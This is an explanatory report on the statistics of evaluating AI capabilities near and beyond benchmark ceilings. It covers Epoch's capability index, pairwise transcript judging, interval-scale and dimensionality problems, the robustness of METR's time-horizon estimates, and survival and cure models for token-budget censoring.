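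Epoch gives a 90% credible interval for each model's position relative to the two anchors. The interval accounts for noise and for uncertainty about difficulties and slopes, but not for the possibility that the logistic curve is wrong or that one number can't describe a model's capability.

### Evidence in the solved tasks

A score leaves out most of what a model produces during a test. Two models may both solve a programming task, one directly and the other after several failed attempts to find the bug. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, tested whether such differences can predict performance on harder tasks.

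The researchers simulated saturation with older models and existing benchmarks in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. For each half-year, they used the models from the previous half-year as references. They classed an item as saturated if the three strongest references all solved it, and as unsaturated otherwise. They measured each new model's ability by applying IRT to the unsaturated items, then tried to predict that ability from the model's transcripts on saturated items it had solved. The main test covered 16 target models, eight from late 2025 and eight from early 2026.

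The best method was pairwise judging. An AI judge compares transcripts from two models for signs of capability, and the references' known abilities serve to convert the judgements into an estimate of θ. Its mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gave every target the average ability of the references. This is a 5.3-fold reduction, or a drop in the typical error from about 1.2 units of θ to 0.5. The other methods used the length and style of a transcript, a numerical representation of its text, or a judge's score for one transcript at a time. The table shows the mean squared errors:

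| Domain | Baseline | Best of the other methods | Pairwise judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 1.29 | 0.26 |

Pairwise judging beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin only in coding and cybersecurity. The baseline was also easy to beat, because new models tend to be better than their predecessors. A baseline that added the usual half-yearly improvement would have been a harder test. But pairwise judging can distinguish between models released in the same period, which the baseline cannot do. Its errors also did not grow as the targets moved further beyond the strongest reference.

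Much of the useful information was in the models' written reasoning, and hiding it raised the error three- to fourfold in coding, cybersecurity and science. This is a practical problem because developers of closed models often do not release that reasoning. In coding, with the reasoning hidden for all models, pairwise judging still beat the baseline on each of six closed models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

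The method failed badly on the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. When the researchers repeated the test for early 2025, the mean squared error in mathematics was 0.24 for three ordinary models and 6.20 for five reasoning models. The judges underestimated the reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units of θ. Hiding the reasoning reduced the error only to 3.37, so the unfamiliar text was at most part of the cause. Pairwise judging failed to beat the baseline in four of the ten periods tested across science and mathematics.

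In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, pairwise judging worked when new models solved tasks in much the same way as older ones, but it could miss most of a jump in capability when they solved them differently. For safety evaluations, underestimating capability is more dangerous than overestimating it.

### Whether capability has units

People are tempted to compare the distances between linked scores as well as their ranks. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so a 10-point gain should in theory be as "impressive" from 100 to 110 as from 140 to 150. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing measure of AI capability supports this kind of comparison. Such comparisons require an interval scale, on which equal differences represent equal amounts, as with degrees Celsius. Lewis argues that the size of the ECI's intervals comes from the assumed logistic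 curve. That curve makes a rise in score from 27% to 50% worth one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% worth two, but nobody has shown independently that the second is twice as large an improvement in capability.

This is an identification problem. Suppose we replace every ability θ with q = exp(θ). The item curve with a = 1 becomes

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{q}{q+\exp(b)}$$

which gives exactly the same probability for every answer. But abilities of 1, 2 and 3 have become 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, so steady progress now looks like acceleration. No number of test results could show which version is right.

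Much the same happens with two popular charts of AI progress. A model's time horizon is how long humans take to complete the tasks on which it is predicted to succeed at a given rate. Ho and colleagues found that time horizon rises roughly exponentially with their capability estimate, and that a steady gain of 0.55 units a year on their scale corresponds to a time horizon that grows 7.6-fold a year. Lewis concludes that the straight line on the capability chart and the steep curve on the time-horizon chart show essentially the same trend with different vertical axes.

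If analysts assume that the logistic curve holds for every benchmark, they can identify differences in ability once they fix a unit. They can identify only the order of the models' abilities if they allow each benchmark its own rising curve, as Mokken scaling does. Lewis notes that existing scores help little in choosing a curve. When Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the line fitted about equally well (an R² of 0.868, compared with 0.864 for the logistic curve).

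The choice of curve matters most near the ceiling. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, scores of 99% and 99.9% are 2.3 units of ability apart. On a straight line that is equally steep at the midpoint, they are 0.04 units apart. Two analysts could therefore fit the same scores equally well and disagree greatly about how far apart the two best models are. The straight line also makes a perfect score a true censored observation, as in the Tobit model.

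Lewis accepts that changing the curve would not change the broad picture much, because ECI values have a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' ranks. The more serious worry is that the benchmarks change along with the models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a clear acceleration in several measures, which seemed to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. Many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time. Lewis found that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 had slopes that were, on average, about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier ones, and suggests that giving reasoning tests to reasoning models may have exaggerated their gains.

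Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. The benchmarks might have become more discriminating, in which case the ECI would have corrected for the change and the acceleration would be real. The older benchmarks may also have shallow estimated slopes because most models tested on them were already near the ceiling.

### More than one kind of ability

Even a ranking is ambiguous if models differ in several independent abilities. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's general index and set a record of 170 on the mathematics index, but on the software engineering index it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167.

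Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, measured how many dimensions a set of benchmark scores contains. The measure is

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where k is the number of benchmarks and the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of their correlation matrix, which show how much of the variation lies along each independent direction. It equals 1 if all the scores rise and fall together and k if they are unrelated. For 295 models on 12 benchmarks it was 2.1, but for the better half of those models it was 4.8. Across a wide range of models, general capability explains most of the differences. Among strong models it explains less, and those are the models whose order people most want to know. When Wang split the 12 benchmarks at random into two halves 500 times, the two halves disagreed about the best model in 92% of cases. Some of that disagreement reflects close scores at the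 top, where even small differences between benchmarks can change the winner.

*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, replaces the single capability with four. The lab wanted to include people on the same scale, and one dimension could not fit them. Most people solve the puzzles in ARC-AGI almost perfectly and do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. The four-axis version predicted left-out scores much better than a single dimension did.

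The extra dimensions required more assumptions, because the lab had scores for only 6% of the combinations of test-taker and benchmark. Without further priors, repeated runs settled on different sets of abilities. The lab therefore assumed that human experts are at least as good as less skilled people at everything, and that new releases in a model family tend to improve. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. One of the four dimensions consists mainly of old question-answering benchmarks. Nobody had tested a model released after mid-2024 on the eight benchmarks that define it most clearly, so the estimates for current models on that dimension come from the prior, much like the ability estimate after a perfect score. The lab suggests running the old benchmarks on current models and adding a ceiling to the curve for saturated benchmarks.

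The *ADELE technical blog* proposes defining a moderate number of basic abilities in advance instead of extracting them from correlations between scores. It argues that one to three extracted factors cannot account for the uneven abilities of language models and predict performance on new tasks poorly. Defining abilities in advance gives each dimension a clear meaning but does not remove the ceiling effect.

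### What an ordering or a prediction can support

Many uses of benchmarks do not need an interval scale. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* made a similar argument before Lewis. It accepts benchmark scores as a rough guide to which model is better and as a way to track milestones, such as whether any model can do a certain task. It rejects using them to judge whether progress has slowed or how far models are from human level. A developer who wants to know whether a new model is better at cyberattacks than its predecessor only needs to rank the two, and a test can do that if it covers the relevant skills and has not saturated.

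Prediction offers another way around the problem. A reader commenting on Lewis's essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, points out that engineers often choose a concrete outcome, build a model that predicts it from what they can measure, and keep checking whether the model works. The choice of scale then makes no difference, since θ and exp(θ) lead to the same predictions. Ho and colleagues' capability estimate predicted time horizons with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. This supports using the estimate as a predictor within the range of models tested, whatever its units mean. Predictions for models beyond that range depend on the relationship continuing to hold.

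A measure that predicts one outcome well may also predict another poorly. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

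## What happens when a time horizon runs past the longest tasks?

METR tests AI agents on tasks that take skilled humans from one second to about 30 hours. It summarizes each model's results as a time horizon, the length of task that the model is estimated to complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure. Unlike a benchmark score, a time horizon has no maximum. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) contrasts it with MMLU, an older benchmark of general knowledge on which the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. When models start to solve METR's hardest tasks, the confidence intervals for their time horizons instead become very wide, because too few failures remain to estimate the limit of their ability.

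### How METR calculates a time horizon

Time Horizon 1.1, the suite METR used for most of 2026, contains 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and defines a task's length as the geometric mean time of their successful attempts only. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that METR had no valid human times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

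Each model typically attempts each task six to eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. METR then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success, p, to the length of the task, t:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-x)}$$

h is the 50% time horizon, and β is a slope that determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the logistic item curve from IRT with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. METR fits each model separately, so the slope belongs to the model instead of the item. METR also weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

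The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate. For 80% it is

$$h_{80} = h\left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, which is close to METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours and the 99% horizon would be about 20 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

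A model's chance of success can differ widely between tasks of the same length, even at its 50% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that this is typical. In 83% of the sets of repeated attempts at a task, the model either succeeded every time or failed every time, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. METR therefore learns much less from running a model again on the same long task than from running it on a new one.

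### Why the intervals become so wide

METR calculates its confidence intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap. It draws task families at random from the suite, with replacement, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within those families, and attempts within those tasks, in the same way. METR fits the curve to the resampled data and repeats the procedure many times. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the 95% interval.

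If a model's horizon is one hour, nearly every artificial data set contains many tasks that are too easy for it and many that are too hard. If the horizon is close to the length of the longest tasks, an artificial data set can leave out most of the long tasks that the model failed. The fitted curve then declines slowly and may not reach 50% until well beyond the longest task.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it. Its upper limit is more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite, so that limit depends on the logistic curve keeping its shape at lengths where METR has no data.

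METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that the tasks behind its original estimates mostly took people 8 hours or less, and that METR needed much longer ones. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take more than 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably, according to Cotra, who works at METR. As a result, individual tasks had a large influence on the model's estimated time horizon. METR's first estimate, before a correction in March 2026, was about 14.5 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed it to something like 8 or 20 hours.

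The estimate for Opus 4.6 was about twice that for GPT-5.2, the previous leader, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. The intervals were so wide that the jump could have been a statistical artefact, though many people took it as evidence that progress was speeding up. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite.

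A similar problem arose when GPT-6 Astra nearly saturated another suite, which measures what models can do without written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* therefore gives the model's horizon as a range, from 8 minutes to 1 hour, with 15 to 40 minutes most likely.

### How failures on easy tasks affect the hard end

METR examined its own method in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a research note published in March. In one test, it changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every attempt on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to just over 2 hours.

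The cause is that one slope has to fit both ends of the curve. The table compares two curves that roughly match METR's results before and after the change:

| Task length | Predicted success with h = 12 hours, β = 0.6 | Predicted success with h = 9 hours, β = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98.1% | 99.7% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 89% |
| 5.5 hours | 61% | 61% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 24% |
| 100 hours | 22% | 9% |

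The steeper curve predicts almost no failures on one-minute tasks, so a single such failure is about seven times as likely under the shallower curve. A few careless mistakes on trivial tasks are therefore enough to flatten the fitted curve. The two curves predict the same success rate at around 5.5 hours, but beyond that the shallower one falls more slowly and reaches 50% at a longer task length. Many failures on tasks of 50 or 100 hours would lower the fitted curve again, but the suite has no tasks that long.

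METR's correction in March involved the same mechanism. Its software had included a penalty on β², which made every curve slightly too flat. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. For weak models, whose horizons lie near the short end of the suite, the penalty had tended to lower the 50% horizon instead.

METR also tried other curves, including some that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 between reasonable methods, and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. To compare the methods, METR left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted the model's results on it. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model gave the best predictions. This is some reason to prefer that curve's estimate for Opus 4.6, a little over 8 hours, but the test can only compare curves over the range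 of task lengths in the suite.

One of the alternatives comes directly from survival analysis. It treats a failed task as a death and the length of the task as the time survived, using a Weibull distribution:

$$p = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{t}{s}\right)^{k}\right)$$

where s sets the time scale and k the shape. If k = 1, the hazard is constant, meaning that each further hour of human work in a task adds the same risk of failure. The 80% horizon would then be about a third of the 50% horizon. METR's Weibull fit for Opus 4.6 puts it at only about a tenth, which corresponds to a k of about 0.5 and a hazard that falls as tasks get longer. This does not have to mean that the model becomes more careful as it works. If it can do some tasks and not others, the ones it can't do account for many of the failures at short lengths, and adding hours does little further harm to the rest.

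Methods that assume no particular curve cannot identify a horizon beyond the longest task. Suppose a model succeeds on 60% of 30-hour tasks and the suite has nothing longer. Its 50% horizon is then right-censored at 30 hours, and more attempts at the existing tasks would not show how far above 30 hours it lies. A logistic curve would put it at 59 hours with a slope of 0.6 and 46 hours with a slope of 0.95. When METR added random noise to the task lengths, local regression, which follows the data without assuming an overall shape, sometimes failed to cross 50%, so METR had no horizon to report.

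### Errors in the length of a task

The estimates also depend on how accurately METR knows the task lengths. METR calculated that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. The tasks that look longest are likely to be the ones whose lengths METR has overestimated most, just as the highest scorers on a test have usually had some luck. This makes the strongest models' 50% horizons too high. Errors in task length tend to make 80% horizons too low, because these are more sensitive to long tasks that METR has mistaken for short ones.

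As a simple check, METR treated every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task. This reduced recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. Some remained above 8 hours, so gross overestimates of how long a few tasks take can't fully explain these long horizons.

METR's other check was SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Since nobody can remove the noise from the recorded lengths, SIMEX adds more and measures the effect. METR created 200 data sets at each of several noise levels and fitted the relationship

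$$\frac{h(\lambda)}{h(0)} = \exp(c\lambda)$$

where λ is the amount of added noise relative to the existing amount and c is the fitted rate of change. Setting λ to −1 then gives an estimate of the horizon without noise. For Opus 4.6, doubling the noise raised the horizon by about 56% on the fitted curve, so removing the noise would lower it by 36%, to 7 hours and 38 minutes. That figure is very uncertain. In the simulations with doubled noise, the effect ranged from nothing to an increase of 150%, and the step from λ = 0 to λ = −1 is itself an extrapolation.

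METR also left out the 15% of its tasks that are public, in case models had seen them in training. This changed the 50% horizon by only 5% to 10% for most models, but cut it by 40% for Opus 4.6. Almost all the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time at one task that Opus 4.5 had never succeeded at. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply good at optimisation tasks, which would make the drop another example of a few tasks having a large effect.

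The results for Opus 4.6 were as follows, with some figures worked out from METR's percentages:

| Analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Standard curve | 12 h | about 1 h 10 min |
| Same slope for every model | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| Lengths capped at 8 hours | about 10–11 h | little change |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| SIMEX | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
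| SIMEX, private tasks only | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

All of these 50% horizons lie within the original interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, though the last is barely inside it. They are also all below 12 hours, even though people often assume that a model near the test ceiling must be better than its estimate. METR's curve already extrapolates beyond the observed failures, and it can extrapolate too far.

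Other evidence suggests that time horizons are higher than estimated. Cotra mentions AI agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than a 12-hour horizon would suggest if taken at face value. However, these projects had unusually precise specifications and were not chosen to be a representative sample of long tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

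The same reanalysis found that the growth rate is much more robust than the horizons. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's speeds would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. If every task takes half as long as METR thinks, every horizon is also half as long, and the doubling time stays the same. But an error that grows with task length would affect the growth rate. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its fastest programmers, it would have underestimated the growth. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

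### Do equal steps in human time mean equal steps in difficulty?

METR's curve assumes that difficulty for an AI model rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at UC Berkeley, tested this in October 2026 with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They began with the version in which all models share a slope, then replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, f:

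$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

where αⱼ is the ability of model j. The function f is a monotone spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces that can bend but never fall. METR had tried splines too, with a separate one for each model, and they had not improved its predictions. Sharing a single spline lets the results of all 26 models determine its shape.

The second version is an explanatory IRT model, which estimates each task's difficulty partly from how long the task takes humans. Two tasks of the same length can then differ in difficulty, either because they belong to different families or because of features specific to each task. The model also allows for positive correlation between repeated attempts at the same task.

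In both versions, difficulty hardly changes for tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long and rises in a nearly straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same distance. Some models' horizons in the 2-to-15-minute range moved outside METR's original 95% intervals.

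Nguyen and Fithian checked their models by predicting results on task families they had left out. Both versions did better than the shared-slope curve on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the three methods gave nearly the same curves, so the improved fit does little to settle whether Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 8 hours or 12.

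The case for extrapolating a time horizon is weaker beyond 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why difficulty should keep rising in a straight line with each doubling of human time, since the curve could flatten again or become unusually steep. If difficulty rose a quarter as fast beyond 30 hours, an improvement that would double the horizon within the suite would multiply it by 16. If difficulty rose twice as fast, the same improvement would multiply the horizon by about 1.4. Existing results can't distinguish between these cases, and intervals from a bootstrap on the existing tasks don't account for them.

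The abilities αⱼ do not require conversion into human time. After rescaling, they matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than the new horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of relative ability even where its figures in hours are inaccurate. But the spacing between abilities on this scale depends on the assumed curve, a drawback Lewis also found in the Epoch index.

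### The longer tasks of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published results from an extended suite in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite includes more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the old one. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing a report in The Information, states that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks the leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. According to Cotra, each doubling took slightly more than six months on average from 2019 to 2025.

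These figures are a rough check on the earlier estimate for Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. If the leading horizon was 12 hours then and doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached 40 hours in about August. If it started at 7.6 hours, the SIMEX estimate, it would have reached 40 in late October. Both dates are compatible with the November results. A start at 5.3 hours, the bottom of the interval, would put the date in December, slightly too late. A start at 66 hours would mean that the best models had since become worse. The longer tasks therefore support the middle of the old interval over its upper end, but we can't tell from them whether METR's original estimate was too high by a half.

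This check is limited because the 3.6-month doubling time is estimated from much the same series of models. A better check would compare a single model's horizons on the old and new suites, though it would still depend on how well METR knows the lengths of the new tasks. If those lengths are as uncertain as the expert estimates in the old suite, a task listed at 40 hours could easily take anywhere from 10 to 160.

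Timing people on such tasks is expensive. METR pays its programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee puts the cost of timing one person on a 160-hour task at $8,000 or more. He also doubts that many experienced programmers would take weeks away from their jobs to do it. At the current pace of AI progress, a suite with a limit of 300 hours instead of 30 would remain useful for only about a year longer.

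Models did less well on the open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Yet the same article reports that METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These grades suggest improvement, but they are hard to reconcile with the staff's judgement unless METR's bar is lower than what its staff would find useful.

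OpenAI has found a similar gap. Its models did worse on real tasks from employees than on the easier and more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. A horizon of a working week therefore applies to tasks with a clear test of success, and may not hold for work that depends on judgment. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain difficult to establish.

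## What would a model have achieved with a larger budget?

A time horizon, like any other score for an agent, depends on how many tokens the agent may use on each task. Evaluators usually record a failure when an agent reaches the token limit, whether it needed a few thousand more tokens or would never have succeeded. We can apply survival analysis to these records by treating tokens used as time, success as the event and the token limit as the point where observation stops.

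### Tokens as time

Let T be the number of tokens an attempt needs to succeed. The survival function

$$S(t) = P(T > t)$$

is the probability that the attempt is still unsolved after t tokens, so the success rate at a budget of t is 1 − S(t). The Kaplan–Meier method, which chemists also use for non-detects, estimates this function without assuming a shape:

$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

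Here the tᵢ are the token counts at which attempts succeed, dᵢ is the number of successes at tᵢ, and nᵢ is the number of attempts still running just before tᵢ.

Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at a task, each capped at 1 million tokens. Four succeed, after 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 million tokens, and the other six reach the cap. The estimate of S falls to 9/10 at the first success, then to 9/10 × 8/9 = 0.8, then to 0.7 and 0.6. The estimated success rate at 1 million tokens is therefore 40%, the same as simple counting gives.

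The Kaplan–Meier method becomes useful when attempts stop at different points. If a server fault ends one of the six unsolved attempts at 0.3 million tokens, counting it as a failure gives a success rate of 40%, and leaving it out gives 44.4%. Kaplan–Meier gives 43.8%, because it counts the attempt among those still running up to 0.3 million tokens and drops it after that.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) applied Kaplan–Meier to 84,540 agent runs, though the event was a lapse instead of a success. At each of 20 steps, an agent could lapse by taking a small reward or wait for a larger one. About 18% of the agents lapsed, and the rest were censored at step 20.

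### Two forecasts from the same ten attempts

Kaplan–Meier gives no estimate beyond the cap. To predict the success rate at 5 million tokens, an analyst has to assume something about the hazard, the rate at which attempts that are still running succeed. The simplest assumption is that the hazard stays constant, which means T has an exponential distribution. The estimated hazard is the number of successes divided by the total number of tokens used. The four successful attempts used 2 million tokens and the six capped ones used 6 million, so the hazard is 4/8, or 0.5 per million tokens. The predicted success rate at 5 million tokens is 1 − exp(−0.5 × 5), or 92%.

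Medical statisticians often use a different model, because some patients never relapse however long a study follows them. A cure model allows for this:

$$S(t) = \pi + (1-\pi)S_0(t)$$

where π is the share of cases that never have the event and S₀ is the survival function of the others. For the agent, suppose 60% of attempts would never succeed, perhaps because of an early mistake that the agent can't undo, and the other 40% succeed at points spread evenly between 0 and 1 million tokens.

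| Budget (million tokens) | Kaplan–Meier | Constant hazard | Cure model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10% | 12% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 22% | 20% |
| 1 | 40% | 39% | 40% |
| 5 | no estimate | 92% | 40% |

The two models fit the ten attempts about equally well, with likelihoods within 5% of each other. *Likelihood inference for cure models* (2026) explains that the likelihood for a censored case includes both the probability that the event never happens and the probability that it happens later. The record of a capped attempt doesn't show whether the attempt would have succeeded later or not at all.

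A thousand more attempts with the same cap would determine the curve very precisely up to 1 million tokens, but they wouldn't identify the success rate at 5 million, which could still be anything from 40% to 100%. *Anytime-valid inference for conditional hazard and survival functions with streaming data* (2026) states that identifying the share π requires observation to continue up to a known point by which every case that can have the event has had it. Evaluators of AI agents rarely know such a point.

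Continuing the six capped attempts from 1 to 2 million tokens each, 6 million in total, would be more informative than starting new ones. If the hazard stayed at 0.5 per million tokens, the chance that all six would fail again would be only 5%. Six more failures would therefore be fairly strong evidence against a constant hazard, though they would not prove that the attempts could never succeed.

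### When an attempt ends with a wrong answer

Many unsuccessful attempts end before the cap because the model submits a wrong answer. If that answer is final, a larger budget would not help the attempt, and statisticians call the outcome a competing event. Treating it as censored would wrongly assume that the attempt could have continued and had the same prospects as those still running.

Suppose that three of the six unsuccessful attempts ended with wrong answers at 0.3 million tokens and the other three reached the cap. If the analyst treats the wrong answers as censored, Kaplan–Meier gives a success rate of 55% at 1 million tokens. The correct figure is still 40%, since four of the ten attempts succeeded. No budget could raise the success rate in this sample above 70%, because three of the attempts ended with wrong answers.

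With competing events, each outcome has its own hazard. If h₁ is the rate of correct answers and h₂ the rate of wrong ones among responses still running, then

$$S(t)=\exp\left(-\int_0^t [h_1(u)+h_2(u)]\,du\right), \qquad F_1(t)=\int_0^t S(u)\,h_1(u)\,du$$

where S(t) is now the probability of having given no final answer by t, and F₁(t) is the probability of having given a correct one. In the likelihood, a response that ends at t with outcome k contributes hₖ(t)S(t), and one that reaches a cap of C contributes S(C).

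Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, fitted a model of this kind, called CRATER, to answers from language models. Ten configurations of open-weight Qwen and Gemma models each answered 2,787 competition mathematics questions ten times, with a cap of 4,096 tokens per response. Only 3.4% of the 278,700 responses reached the cap. In CRATER, each hazard depends on features of the question's text and on the number of tokens generated so far, with separate adjustments for each configuration and outcome.

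The hazard of a correct answer rose early and then fell in all ten configurations. Letting the hazards vary with the token count reduced the error of the predicted probabilities by only 3% on new questions. It helped more in predicting whether at least one of up to ten attempts would succeed within various budgets. After a further calibration step, the average error was 0.9 percentage points, compared with 6.4 for constant hazards.

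Jiang and colleagues also used CRATER to choose a model and a token budget for each question. At hypothetical prices, this cost 53% less than always using the strongest model, while the share of correct answers fell from 97.3% to 96.4%. Most of the chosen budgets were equal to the full cap, so the saving came largely from using cheaper models.

CRATER covers only budgets up to 4,096 tokens, but the counts behind it put an upper bound on what a model could have scored with a larger budget. The bound is the score if every response that reached the cap had ended correctly. Qwen2.5 14B answered 77.9% of the test questions correctly and reached the cap in 0.2% of its responses, so it could have scored at most 78.1%. Qwen3.5 9B answered 88.2% correctly and reached the cap in 9.7% of its responses, so it could have scored at most 97.9%.

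Dropping the unfinished attempts can also mislead. *Scientific Agents* (2026) tested whether telling an agent to act as a particular kind of scientist helps with biology problems. Agents with this prompt solved 46.7% of the problems, compared with 56.7% without it, but they also ran out of tokens or time more often, in 88 of 180 attempts compared with 61. Among the attempts that finished in the first round, both groups solved about 88%. These similar rates don't show that the agents reasoned equally well, because the prompt affected which attempts finished.

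### Bounds on the effort a task will take

Evaluators can save money by running only some tasks for a long time. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) uses this idea to set, before each task starts, an upper bound on how many interactions an agent will need to succeed. The bounds are meant to hold for a chosen share of tasks, such as 90%.

The PROBE method uses a random draw to decide whether to run the agent up to the bound. If the chance of a run is one in four and the agent doesn't succeed within the bound, that miss counts as four, to account for misses on tasks that nobody ran. PROBE raises later bounds when there are too many misses and lowers them when there are too few. It avoids dependent censoring because the draw does not depend on how a run is going.

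In tests on software engineering, document retrieval and instruction following, PROBE came close to the 90% target. Uncalibrated predictions fell short of that target, and a simpler weighting method produced looser bounds than necessary. In the software engineering test, PROBE predicted the length of recorded runs, which is not quite the same as time to success.

The guarantee applies on average across a stream of tasks, so the bounds could fail far more often on the hardest ones. PROBE also needs some runs to go as far as the bound, so it can't produce reliable bounds beyond the largest budget evaluators are willing to spend. And if an agent can never solve 20% of the tasks, no set of finite bounds can hold for 90% of them.

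### What happened when evaluators raised the cap

None of these methods can replace running agents for longer, and the results of longer runs have varied widely. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by AI safety institutes and other government bodies. Two unnamed models attempted capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent must find a hidden string by exploiting security flaws. On Cybench, the harder of two benchmarks, Model E succeeded in about 10% of attempts and hit the token limit in about 81% of its failures. Doubling the limit from 2.5 to 5 million tokens made almost no difference, although the success rate would have been about 83% if every attempt that hit the limit had eventually succeeded.

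Model F succeeded in about 8% of its attempts on Cybench. Only 19% of its failures hit the token limit, and in most of the others it had already called a tool that let it give up. Giving up is a competing event, like a wrong answer, so more tokens alone could have raised its success rate to at most 26%.

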